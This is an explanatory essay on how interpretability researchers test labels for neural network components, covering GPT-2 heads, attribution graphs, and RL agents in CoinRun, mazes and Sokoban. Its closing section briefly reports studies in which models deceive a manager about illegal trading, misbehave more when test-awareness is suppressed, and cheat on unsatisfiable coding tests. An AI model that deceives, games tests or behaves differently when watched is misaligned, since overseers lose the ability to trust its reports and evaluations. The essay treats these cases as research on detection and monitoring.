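Like the name movers, the two heads attended to names, but they lowered the logit of a name instead of raising it. Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would add if all its attention were on one name. In 98% of cases, that name was among the five tokens the two heads lowered most, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called the two heads "Negative Name Mover Heads" and speculated that such heads help the model hedge, since training heavily penalises confident mistakes.

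This label is better supported than most unit labels because it rests on an intervention and not just on a list of top examples. But the test sentences came from 15 templates, and the answer was always a name.

### "Copy suppression"

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied L10H7 on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages that resembles GPT-2's training text. They concluded that the head's main role is to lower the logit of a token that has already appeared in the text and that earlier parts of the model favour, whether or not the token is a name. The head does this by attending to the token's earlier appearance.

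| Text so far | Token that earlier layers favour and the head lowers | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | Mary |
| All's fair in love and | love | war |
| Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe | Adobe | passwords |

In the second example, earlier layers favour repeating "love" after "and". L10H7 attends to the first "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. The same process occurs in the sentence about Mary. The name movers have already made "Mary" the leading prediction, and "Mary" appears earlier in the sentence, so the head attends to it and lowers its logit. This time the prediction was right, so the head makes the correct answer slightly less likely, but "Mary" remains the model's first choice.

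"Negative name mover" correctly describes the first row but gives no reason to expect the other two. Wang and colleagues could not tell the two labels apart with their sentences, because the token the model was about to repeat was always a name. The "Donkey Kong transistors" arose in the same way, from a set of tasks too narrow to distinguish a specific function from a general one.

McDougall and colleagues first sampled from the 5% of completions where removing L10H7 did the most harm. These completions accounted for half of the head's benefit to the model, and 80% of the sample met their conditions for copy suppression. They then examined the head's weights and found that, for 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token made it one of the ten that the head suppressed most. They also compared each predicted token with every token the head could attend to, and 95.7% of predicted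 tokens matched most strongly with themselves.

### What 76.9% of a head's effect means

The most quoted figure in "Copy Suppression" comes from removing everything the head does except copy suppression. At each token, the researchers kept the head's output only for the 5% of source tokens that the model was already predicting most strongly. They then kept only the part of that output that lowers the source token's own logit, and replaced the rest with the head's average output.

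They measured how far this changed the model's predictions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. With $\bar D_{\text{kept}}$ for the average change when only copy suppression remains, and $\bar D_{\text{removed}}$ for the change when they replaced the head's whole direct effect with its average,

$$\text{share explained}=1-\frac{\bar D_{\text{kept}}}{\bar D_{\text{removed}}}=76.9\%.$$

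If removing the head's whole effect changes the predictions by 100 units, removing everything except copy suppression changes them by about 23. The 76.9% figure is therefore the share of the head's effect that copy suppression accounts for, not how often the head suppresses copies. The share was higher where the head mattered most, reaching 88.1% in the top 1% of cases.

The label still leaves open exactly when the head suppresses a copy and how strongly, which McDougall and colleagues do not explain. They also found that the head's attention depends on more than which token is leading. The 5% filter is also a loose test, since it preserved 95.2% of the effect when applied alone. The restriction on the head's output is stricter, and preserved 81.1% when applied alone.

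Another test used repeated sequences of random tokens. Some heads make the model less likely to continue the repetition, and L10H7 had the strongest such effect of any head in GPT-2 small. It also ranked first for copy suppression in the name sentences. This is useful evidence because the random sequences have no grammar and don't describe people giving things to each other.

L10H7 also makes the model less overconfident, which fits Wang and colleagues' guess about hedging and suggests a third possible label, "calibration head". McDougall and colleagues consider whether training produced the head to reduce overconfidence or to correct crude copying by earlier layers, and leave the question open. "Copy suppression" describes what the head contributes now, as Cummins's definition requires. "Calibration head" would be a claim about why training produced it, which is closer to Millikan's proper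 function, and the same ablations can't settle that.

An old label can also stay in use after evidence supports a better one. Haklay and colleagues quote an answer in which GPT-5, asked about the name task, describes L10H7 as a "Negative name mover (subject suppressor)". "Subject suppressor" is wrong even for the original task, in which the head mainly lowers the score of the correct name, not that of the subject, "John".

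### When later components compensate

Wang and colleagues also removed all three name movers at once, expecting the model to fail. The correct name's lead fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they called backup name movers, had begun to raise that name's score. This ablation alone would suggest that the name movers are almost irrelevant, although they account for most of that lead in the intact model.

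Researchers call this self-repair. Unlike a monkey's recovery over minutes or weeks, it requires no relearning, because later components respond to what is missing within the same run. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units so that the network learns to work without them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ruled this out as a general explanation by finding self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. Using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete plays, they removed one layer's attention at a time. When the removed attention was in a middle layer, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

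Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single heads on general text. A head's direct effect (DE) is what its output adds to the correct token's logit, not counting any influence on later components. Self-repair is then

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}.$$

In their example, removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, so self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the later components overcompensated, and the model predicted the token better without the head.

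Some of this happens without any component taking over. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that reflects its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the factor drops to $S'$ and everything else counts for more. For a head in the last layer,

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

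A head might have a direct effect of 0.5 on a correct token's logit of 15. If removing the head raises the ratio $S/S'$ from 1 to just 1.02, the logit changes by $0.30-0.51=-0.21$, less than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling could account for around 30% of self-repair.

Copy suppression accounts for another part of the self-repair. When the name movers are removed, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so L10H7 and L11H10 suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in the name task to these two heads. Both heads are still doing exactly what they are labeled as doing, but the result looks like a backup system. The backup name movers, by contrast, start attending to the name and strengthen its prediction.

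### Which importance score to trust

Because of self-repair, two sensible measures of a component's importance can disagree. One is its direct effect on the output in the intact model. The other is its total effect, which is how much the output changes when researchers remove the component and let later components respond. McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers, even though removing a layer can also disrupt the layers that depend on it. The two measures were only weakly correlated except in the late layers.

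They conclude that a small effect of ablation doesn't show that a component is unimportant, and they apply this to earlier studies, such as the one by Morcos and colleagues. The warning is fair, but nobody measured how the image classifiers' later layers responded, so we don't know whether the classifiers repaired themselves in the same way.

Which score to use for the role claim depends on the question. The direct effect shows which heads produce the answer, and by that measure the name movers deserve their label. The total effect shows whether the model would still answer correctly without them. Neuroscientists who silence cells in a monkey can usually measure only the total effect, because they can't keep the rest of the brain unchanged.

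The measured effect also depends on what replaces the component's activity. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their average did more damage than setting them to zero. Wang and colleagues found that setting activity to zero gave noisy results in GPT-2, and instead used averages from sentences with unrelated names. These averages preserve the information that a name belongs in a certain place and remove only which name it is. An ablation therefore measures a component's contribution relative to the chosen replacement, so a label based on the ablation also depends on that choice.

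Even the direct effect can mislead if the next layer cancels it. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next one adds. In five of seven families of language model, the two contributions pointed partly in opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both contributions are equally large, the second layer undoes about a fifth of the first on average, but some parts of a contribution are cancelled in full and others are reinforced. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution changed the next layer's correction with it.

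This happens while the model runs normally, with nothing removed. A feature found in one layer's output and labeled "mentions a date" may be gone a layer later, before most of the model could use it. Patrawala and colleagues did not find this pattern in GPT-2, so L10H7 is not an example of it, although L10H7 also reduces what earlier parts of the model have added.

### Patching part of a component

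Activation patching changes a component without removing it. A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", stores the activity of one component, and inserts that activity while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the component apparently carries the location. The researcher can also replace only one direction in the component's activity, which is a particular mixture of its units, and can search automatically for the direction that changes the answer most reliably.

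Makelov and colleagues argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that such a direction can change the answer in the expected way without being what the model normally uses. A network with three hidden units is enough to show how. Let the input be a number $x$, and let

$$h_1=x,\qquad h_2=0,\qquad h_3=x,\qquad y=2h_2+h_3.$$

The output is always $x$, and only $h_3$ carries it there. Unit 1 contains the right information, but nothing reads it. Unit 2 strongly affects the output but never changes. Now patch the direction that mixes units 1 and 2 equally, with a second input $x'$ as the source. This adds $(x'-x)/2$ to both units, and the output becomes

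$$y=2\cdot\frac{x'-x}{2}+x=x'.$$

The patch works perfectly, but it does so by taking information from a unit that has no effect on the output and passing it through a unit that is normally inactive. Patching either unit alone would not have changed the output. A researcher who saw only that the patch worked might wrongly conclude that this direction carries information from input to output in the unpatched network.

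Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend this kind of search in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion can also include intuitive and desirable explanations, and that the illusions found in practice came from how that team trained and evaluated its searches. They still credit the examples with moving the field forward.

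The three-unit network shows that a successful patch is not enough to prove a role claim. It doesn't show how often the problem occurs in real models, which is much of what the two sides disagree about. One useful check is to see whether the part of the direction that affects the output varies on ordinary inputs. In the three-unit network, it never does. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) identifies another assumption behind scores for such patches, which is that different variables occupy separate parts of the network's activity. If one unit helps to represent both a city and a language, a patch meant to change the city may also change the language.

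### Finding a fact and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) questioned whether editing a component and seeing a fact change confirms that the component stores the fact. A successful edit to that component does not show that the edit had to be made there, that it was the best place to edit, or that edits work better where the evidence for storage is stronger.

One study tested whether locating a fact in a network helps predict which layer to edit to change it. To locate the fact, the researchers corrupted the input with noise, then restored the activity of one layer at a time to see which layer brought back the right answer. They then edited the weights of different layers to change the fact. How much restoring a layer helped recover the answer was almost no help in predicting how well editing that layer would work, and edits to other layers often succeeded.

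This does not refute the first method, because restoring a layer tests what carries the fact during one run, while editing tests where changing the weights can override it. But it means that a successful edit is not enough to support the label "stores the fact that the Colosseum is in Rome." Stimulating a monkey's brain raises the same difficulty, since applying current to an area can change a decision that doesn't normally depend on that area.

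### From one task to another

Labels chosen on one task sometimes hold on another, even though "negative name mover" was changed to "copy suppression". *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick, compares how GPT-2 medium, a larger model, does the name task and a task about the colours of objects on a table. About 78% of the heads involved were the same, but some of the heads that suppress wrong answers on the name task did not do so on the colour task. When the researchers made four heads behave as they do on the name task, accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. This strongly supports the labels, because they predicted how an intervention would affect performance on a task that was not used to choose them.

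In other cases a head responds the same way in two tasks but the rest of the model uses its output differently, so the response claim carries over and the readout claim does not. Earlier work described induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in a text, such a head makes "Potter" more likely after the next "Harry". Wang and colleagues found induction heads in the name task too, but there, other heads use their output as a sign of where the repeated name first occurred.

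Even within one task, a label can depend on the wording. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeated the correct name, such as "Mary had a good day", just before John gives something away. Both names now occurred twice, so detecting a duplicate no longer identified the right one. The model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of these cases, up from 0.7% with the original wording. Repeating the other name instead caused no such increase. Wang and colleagues predicted this failure from their account of the circuit, although they admit that someone could have found it without that account.

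### Attribution graphs

Finding the circuit for the name task took months of manual work on one small model. Attribution graphs, which Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), automate much of it and work on larger models. They cover one prompt at a time:

1. A trained substitute replaces part of each layer with sparse features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. A feature can contribute to several later layers.
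2. For the chosen prompt, the researchers keep the attention weights and the scaling factors as they were in the original model. They add an error term wherever the substitute's activity differs from the original's.
3. With these fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is just its activation multiplied by a number, so a program can calculate every connection and discard the weak ones.
4. The researchers label the remaining features, group similar ones, and test the resulting account by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

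*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This tests the labels against what the features do, as well as what activates them.

Some features' labels also held outside the prompt that suggested them. One feature, labelled as adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, was active in text with no explicit sum, such as a journal citation where the year can be worked out from the volume number. Like the adder in the microprocessor, it seems to perform one operation for many purposes.

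The researchers acknowledge several limits of the method. It gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. The error terms represent unexplained activity. The substitute may also reach the same answer by a different mechanism, which is why the interventions in the original model matter. Because each graph covers one prompt, a claim about a feature's general role needs many graphs, or a study of its weights like the one McDougall and colleagues did for L10H7.

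Because the method keeps attention weights fixed, a graph for "All's fair in love and" could show information passing from "love" through L10H7 to the output, but not why the head attended to "love", which is half of what "copy suppression" explains. Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers extended the method to attention in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, which breaks down a head's attention into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending token and one at the token it attends to.

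## Artificial networks that control an agent

To test L10H7, researchers gave GPT-2 small a text, recorded its prediction and moved on to an unrelated text. A network that controls an agent doesn't get a fresh start each time. Its action changes its surroundings, which then supply its next input:

$$a_t=\pi(o_t),\qquad o_{t+1}=E(o_t,a_t).$$

Here $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$, $\pi$ is the network, $a_t$ is its action and $E$ is the environment.

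If editing one component changes the action on 1% of steps, the chance of at least one changed action over 100 steps is about 63%. The effect on the agent depends on the environment. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, one wrong push can make a level unsolvable, while in a maze the agent can usually turn round. In one version of the video game CoinRun, three of the nine actions do nothing, so an edit that swapped one of them for another would change the network's output without changing the game.

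### A robot judged from still images

A robot experiment shows that researchers miss information about a network when they leave out the feedback between its commands and its later inputs. In *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018) studied networks that guide a metal loop along a curving wire without touching it. They trained the same design from scratch five times. In each network, they divided the second-to-last layer into ten groups of neurons, set one group at a time to zero, and compared the network's commands on 24 images with those of the intact network.

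Each removal shifted the commands in one direction, whatever the image showed. Removing certain groups, for example, moved the sideways command strongly to the right. Lillian and colleagues found similar groups across the five networks and concluded that functions are localised, much as they are in the brain. But a group that pushes left on every image acts more like a constant offset than like a response to left-hand bends.

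The test also shows only a group's effect on the next command, because the robot never followed a wire with a group missing. Suppose the missing group adds a drift of $b$ millimetres per step, and the network corrects a fraction $k$ of whatever error $e$ it sees:

$$e_{t+1}=(1-k)\,e_t+b.$$

The error settles at $b/k$. With a drift of 1 mm per step and a correction of a quarter of the error per step, the loop settles 4 mm off centre. Without correction, it would be 100 mm off after 100 steps. Whether the group matters for following the wire therefore depends on how much room the loop has and how well the rest of the network corrects errors, neither of which can be determined from the still images.

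### Blinding a CoinRun agent

In CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the far end of the level. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a convolutional network to play the game by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. At each step the network receives one small image and has no memory of earlier ones. It outputs a probability for each action and a value, which is roughly an estimate of its chance of finishing the level.

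To find features worth labelling, they asked which activations contributed to the value. If $A$ is the list of activations in a layer and $F$ is everything later in the network, the contribution of each activation is

$$A\odot\int_0^1\nabla F(\alpha A)\,d\alpha,$$

where $\nabla F$ measures how sensitive the value is to each activation and $\alpha$ scales all of them up from zero. The contributions add up to the difference between the value for this image and the value when the whole layer is silent. A program then grouped channels whose contributions tended to occur together, and the researchers labelled each group from the image patches that activated it most. The labels included "buzzsaw obstacle", "coin" and "enemy moving left".

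This procedure is better than using top examples alone because it ignores features that the value doesn't depend on. It still leaves some doubt about how later layers use a feature. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the end of a level should raise the value by 2 percentage points, the network could add 1 for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The total is the same, but in the second case the wall lowers the value.

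To test the role claim, Hilton and colleagues made the agent partly blind. For a feature with direction $v$, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

$$P=I-\frac{vv^{\top}}{\lVert v\rVert^2},$$

which removes the part of the activity that lies along $v$ and leaves the rest alone. They then let each version of the agent play 10,000 levels and recorded what it had collided with when it failed.

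| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with buzzsaws made invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Without the buzzsaw feature, the agent hit buzzsaws about 34 times as often and did no worse with enemies. This is good evidence for the role claim, because the label predicted how the agent would fail over whole games. The edit to the enemy feature was less precise, since collisions with enemies moving right also rose eightfold. Enemies can turn round, so some of these collisions may involve enemies that were still moving left when the agent failed to notice them.

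The last row shows how much of the agent's ability to see buzzsaws depends on the labelled feature. Hiding the buzzsaws raised the failure rate by about 32 percentage points, and removing the feature raised it by about 12, or 39% as much. Hilton and colleagues tried repeating the procedure but could not make the agent more than about 50% blind to buzzsaws without harming its other abilities. The feature does detect buzzsaws, but they conclude that the network has other ways to detect them.

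Some errors in the features did not affect what the agent did. At one point a yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin feature, and the value rose from 95% to 98%. At another, the crouching character activated the buzzsaw feature, and the value dropped from 94% to 85%. Each error lasted a single step, but would count against the label if the feature were tested on a still image.

A correctly labeled feature also may not help when the agent needs it. In one level that the agent failed, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw while the character was in mid-air. The agent steered towards the hidden buzzsaw, which reappeared too late to avoid. The network had no memory, so it could use the feature only while the buzzsaw was visible.

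### Coins, or the end of the level?

The coin feature responds strongly to coins, but also to a white square that the game paints in the top left of the image to show that the character is moving right at full speed. A coin never appears in the left half of the image during normal play, partly because the agent runs to the right with the coin always ahead of it. The feature's two meanings therefore rarely conflict.

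During training in CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level, so an agent that seeks the coin and one that just runs to the end behave alike. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a slightly different version of the game and then moved the coin elsewhere. The agents often ran past it to the end of the level. "Coin detector" may still correctly describe what a component of such an agent responds to, but it would be wrong to say that the component makes the agent seek coins.

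Labels of this kind also depend on varied training. When Hilton and colleagues trained agents on only 100 levels, two researchers judged an average of 20% of the features interpretable, compared with 84% for agents trained on 100,000 levels. The agents trained on 100 levels completed about 63% of new levels, while those trained on 100,000 completed over 99%. The interpretability judgements are rough, since for one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The difference is still plausible, because an agent that can memorise its levels has less need to recognise objects such as buzzsaws.

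A network can also perform well on familiar data without learning sensible features. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, trained networks to predict the reward in CoinRun. Their errors were low on test data similar to the training data, but they badly mispredicted the reward in unfamiliar situations, and interpretability tools indicated that they did not adequately represent the relevant features. These networks only predict reward and don't play the game, so the study tests only the response claim.

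### Eleven channels that track the cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a piece of cheese in a maze. For one of these agents, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 corner during training. When the experimenters put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for the parts of this network that direct the agent to the cheese. They first examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a point they called the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. A simple statistical model that used three distances, such as the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. The agent therefore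 pursues different destinations depending on the maze, which is a problem for any label that gives it a single goal.

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 map of the maze. Mini and colleagues picked out by eye 11 channels that had positive activity where the cheese was. They then replaced the activity of these channels with activity from another maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the replacement should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes.

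Across 200 mazes, using a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. This supports the claim that later layers use these channels largely as a sign of where the cheese is. The changes that occurred with the cheese in the same place show that the channels also carry something else that influences the action.

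In another, less favourable comparison, Mini and colleagues measured the average change in action probabilities over all open squares in 30 mazes, then repeated the test with 11 other randomly chosen channels.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 "cheese-tracking" channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

About 70% of the disruption remains when the position of the cheese is the same, and this remainder is larger than the disruption from replacing random channels. If "cheese-tracking" were a complete description, the top-left figure should be close to zero. Mini and colleagues accept that the result is weaker than their hypothesis predicts, and suggest that they may have happened to pick channels with large effects in general. The measure also includes many squares in corridors, where the cheese's position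 may hardly affect which way to go. The decision squares are a fairer test of what the channels do when the agent has a choice.

### Steering the agent through the maze

Mini and colleagues also removed the cheese and tried to steer the agent by setting one activation in channel 55, one of the eleven, to a high value at a chosen place on the map. The agent often went there, although the edit changed only one of the layer's 32,768 activations. It sometimes ignored the edit, as it sometimes ignores real cheese, and it was harder to steer to places far from the route to the top-right corner.

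They scored each target with the average probability of taking the right step, using the geometric mean over the direct path of $n$ steps:

$$P=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\right)^{1/n},$$

where $a_i$ is the action that leads along the path from square $s_i$. On 13 × 13 mazes, the score averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either, so other parts of the network must also detect it.

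The small difference between 0.647 and 0.695 compounds over many steps. If every step of a 20-step path had these probabilities, the chance of following the whole path would be 0.017% in one case and 0.069% in the other, about four times as high. Both figures are tiny because they require every step to follow the path. An agent that takes a wrong turn, comes back and then reaches the target has been steered successfully, but this measure doesn't count that run as a success.

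Another experiment gives evidence about whether these channels represent a goal, as Mini and colleagues describe them, or just a location. They computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the layer's activity for a maze without cheese from its activity for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector from the layer's activity while the agent ran made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. In most of the mazes they show, subtracting the vector had the same effect as hiding the cheese. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze.

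If the vector controlled how much the agent wants cheese, adding it should strengthen the pursuit wherever the cheese is. The results fit better with the vector representing that cheese is at a particular location than with it driving the agent to get cheese. The experiments support the claim that this information helps bring the agent to the cheese, but the label "goal" implies more than that.

### Reading a plan in Sokoban

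In Sokoban, the agent must push four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network that plays the game well without any built-in method for looking ahead. It has three layers with memory, each with 32 channels that form a map of the board, and runs through all three layers three times before each move.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether the network's activity contains a plan. They trained linear probes to predict, from the activity at each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto that square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. The correct answer is "never" if the agent will not do so again.

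These labels are unusual because they refer to the future. An experimenter can check whether an edge is present when an edge detector fires, but can't tell whether a probe is right until the agent has finished the level. The probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the board, so they were not just computing the solution from the board. The directions they predicted usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers held the agent still for the first five steps, the predictions improved with each extra pass through the network.

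To test whether these routes determine what the agent does, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long solution. Left alone, the agent takes the short one. They added the probe's "never" vector at squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one:

$$g'_{x,y}=g_{x,y}+w_k,$$

where $g_{x,y}$ is the activity at one square and $w_k$ is the probe's weights for the answer they wanted the network to represent. They repeated the "never" edit at every step, and counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

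In the third layer, edits to the agent's own route succeeded in 98.8% of levels, compared with 27.8% for random vectors of about the same size. Edits to a box's route succeeded in 80.6%, compared with 4.1% for random vectors. In the first layer, edits to a box's route succeeded in only 56.2%, compared with 31.5% for random vectors. Results varied widely between random vectors, so a comparison with just one would have been nearly worthless. The results support both the readout claim and the role claim, because the network used the edited activity as a route and still finished the level.

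### The same labels on harder levels

Those levels were simple and made for the purpose. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network of the same design and tested similar probes on difficult levels from a standard collection. They raised the activity along a probe's direction $p$ only as far as necessary to reach a chosen level $\alpha$:

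$$h'=h+\frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\max(0,\;\alpha-p\cdot h).$$

The table gives the F1 score, an accuracy measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms, and the share of edits that changed the agent's action as intended. In the last column, an edit counts as successful if it works for any of the alternative directions or choices, excluding moves that would obviously trap a box.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
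|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicts slightly better than the probe for the agent's direction, and editing along either probe has little effect. The response claim is fairly accurate for both, but these edits give little support for a role claim.

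The result for the agent's direction isn't directly comparable with the 98.8% from the hand-made levels, because the two studies used different networks, edits and criteria. The difference in levels may also explain much of the apparent contradiction. In the hand-made levels, all the boxes lay in one region and the edit only had to affect how the agent walked there. On a hard level, the agent is often pushing a box, and its next step then depends on where the box has to go. A label can therefore predict behaviour well in a situation built to isolate it but poorly in ordinary play.

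The effects of the edits were often temporary too. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped intervening, the agent usually made a better plan and followed that instead. They suggest this happened because they had edited only one square, so the rest of the network's activity still conflicted with the edited plan. A neuroscientist might call this compensation, but it doesn't require a spare component, because the network receives the board as input again at every move and updates its plan.

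An agent's actions can also give its network more time to compute. At the start of a level, the agent often walks in a circle. The 2024 study found that the plans read by the probes changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. Making the agent stand still for six extra steps at the start raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%, which supports the explanation that the circles give the network time to improve its plan. During a circle, a component labelled "move left" does make the agent move left, but where the agent ends up doesn't matter.

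### Channels that hold the plan

Probes combine many channels, and some of these may only correlate with the plan. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, therefore inspected the 96 channels of the same network one by one. They labelled 59 as "path channels", which are active at squares where a box or the agent will later move in a particular direction. The other 37 held the next action or the positions of objects, or had no clear meaning.

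To test whether the path channels store the plan, they erased each channel's memory of the previous step and let the network recompute its activity from the current image and the other channels. This is a good test of a claim about memory because it removes only the channel's ability to carry information forward. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which lowered the share by 41.3%.

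They then edited channels to make the agent take a different action, using 10,000 moves. Edits to the box-movement channels worked in 86.3% of cases, and edits to the agent-movement channels in 53.2%. Edits to channels labelled "next action" worked in 98.9% or 99.7% of cases, depending on the group. These last figures are less impressive because such channels lie just before the output, so editing them is close to choosing the action directly.

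Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find "a predictive, not causal representation". The evidence for this is good for the agent's movement, where the channels scored 53.2% and the earlier probe 20.7%. It is weaker for boxes, where the channels scored 86.3% and the probe 82.5%, with overlapping margins of error. The box probe seems to have found much the same thing as the channels.

The connections between these channels explain how the network builds a route. Some weights extend a path one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Walls produce negative activity, which travels back along a path and erases its last few steps. Where two directions compete at a square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. In one level, when the researchers forced the activity at a wall to be positive, the network's plan went through the wall.

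The account also predicted how to improve the network on larger boards. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and its plans faded on longer routes. When the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the network could solve a 40 × 40 level. This was a demanding test, because nobody had chosen the label using that board. They also found similar channels and connections in four other networks that they trained from different random starting weights.

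When two boxes have to cross the same square at different times and in different directions, the network keeps the later move in a long-term channel until the agent has made the earlier one. It then copies the later move to a short-term channel. An experimenter who compared the long-term channel only with the next few moves would mistakenly conclude that it predicts the wrong direction.

Whether "plan" is the right word depends on how much it implies. Bush and colleagues require that an agent form possible sequences of actions, evaluate them and act on the result, and they argue that this network does. The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues found a sequence of future actions that influences behaviour. It found no sign that the network scores several complete plans and picks the best, but they had low confidence in that negative result. In the later account, which lies between these two,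 activity in the path channels acts somewhat like a score because the stronger path wins. This activity does not measure a path's length, and the network tends to choose short routes because they connect to the target sooner. All three accounts provide good support for the label "stores the intended route", but whether the network "evaluates plans" still depends partly on the definition.

### Language models that use tools

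A language model becomes an agent when a program carries out its commands, such as running code or sending an email, and feeds the results back to it. Researchers usually find directions in a model's activity for properties such as deception by comparing that activity on short contrasting prompts. A long task is a harder test of these labels, because much of what the model reads is its own earlier output.

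Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested such a direction in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They trained probes on simple examples of honesty and deception and applied them to Llama 3.3 70B in more realistic scenarios. In one, the model acts as a stock trader that uses an illegal tip and then hides this from its manager. The probe scored the deceptive reply higher than the honest one in 96% to 99.9% of pairs, depending on the dataset. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies, it detected 95% to 99% of deceptive replies.

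This strongly supports the response claim, but it doesn't show that the direction causes deception, because nobody changed the direction. False alarms also matter more in long tasks. If they were independent, an honest agent that produced 200 replies would have about an 87% chance of setting off at least one.

Anthropic has changed such directions in experiments. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that suppressing internal representations related to being in a test made the model misbehave more often in some settings. This supports a claim about the representations' role, since recognising a test apparently contributed to the good behaviour. It is also a reason to interpret the model's test results with caution.

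*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), also from Anthropic, studied directions for emotions in the same model and comes closest to a closed-loop test. In coding tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet, activity along the "desperate" direction rose as the model's attempts failed. Strengthening this direction made the model more likely to cheat on the tests, and strengthening "calm" made it less likely. The model's failures changed its input, which raised the activity, which in turn made cheating more likely. The result supports a claim about the direction's role in the model's behavior, but not the claim that the model feels desperate.

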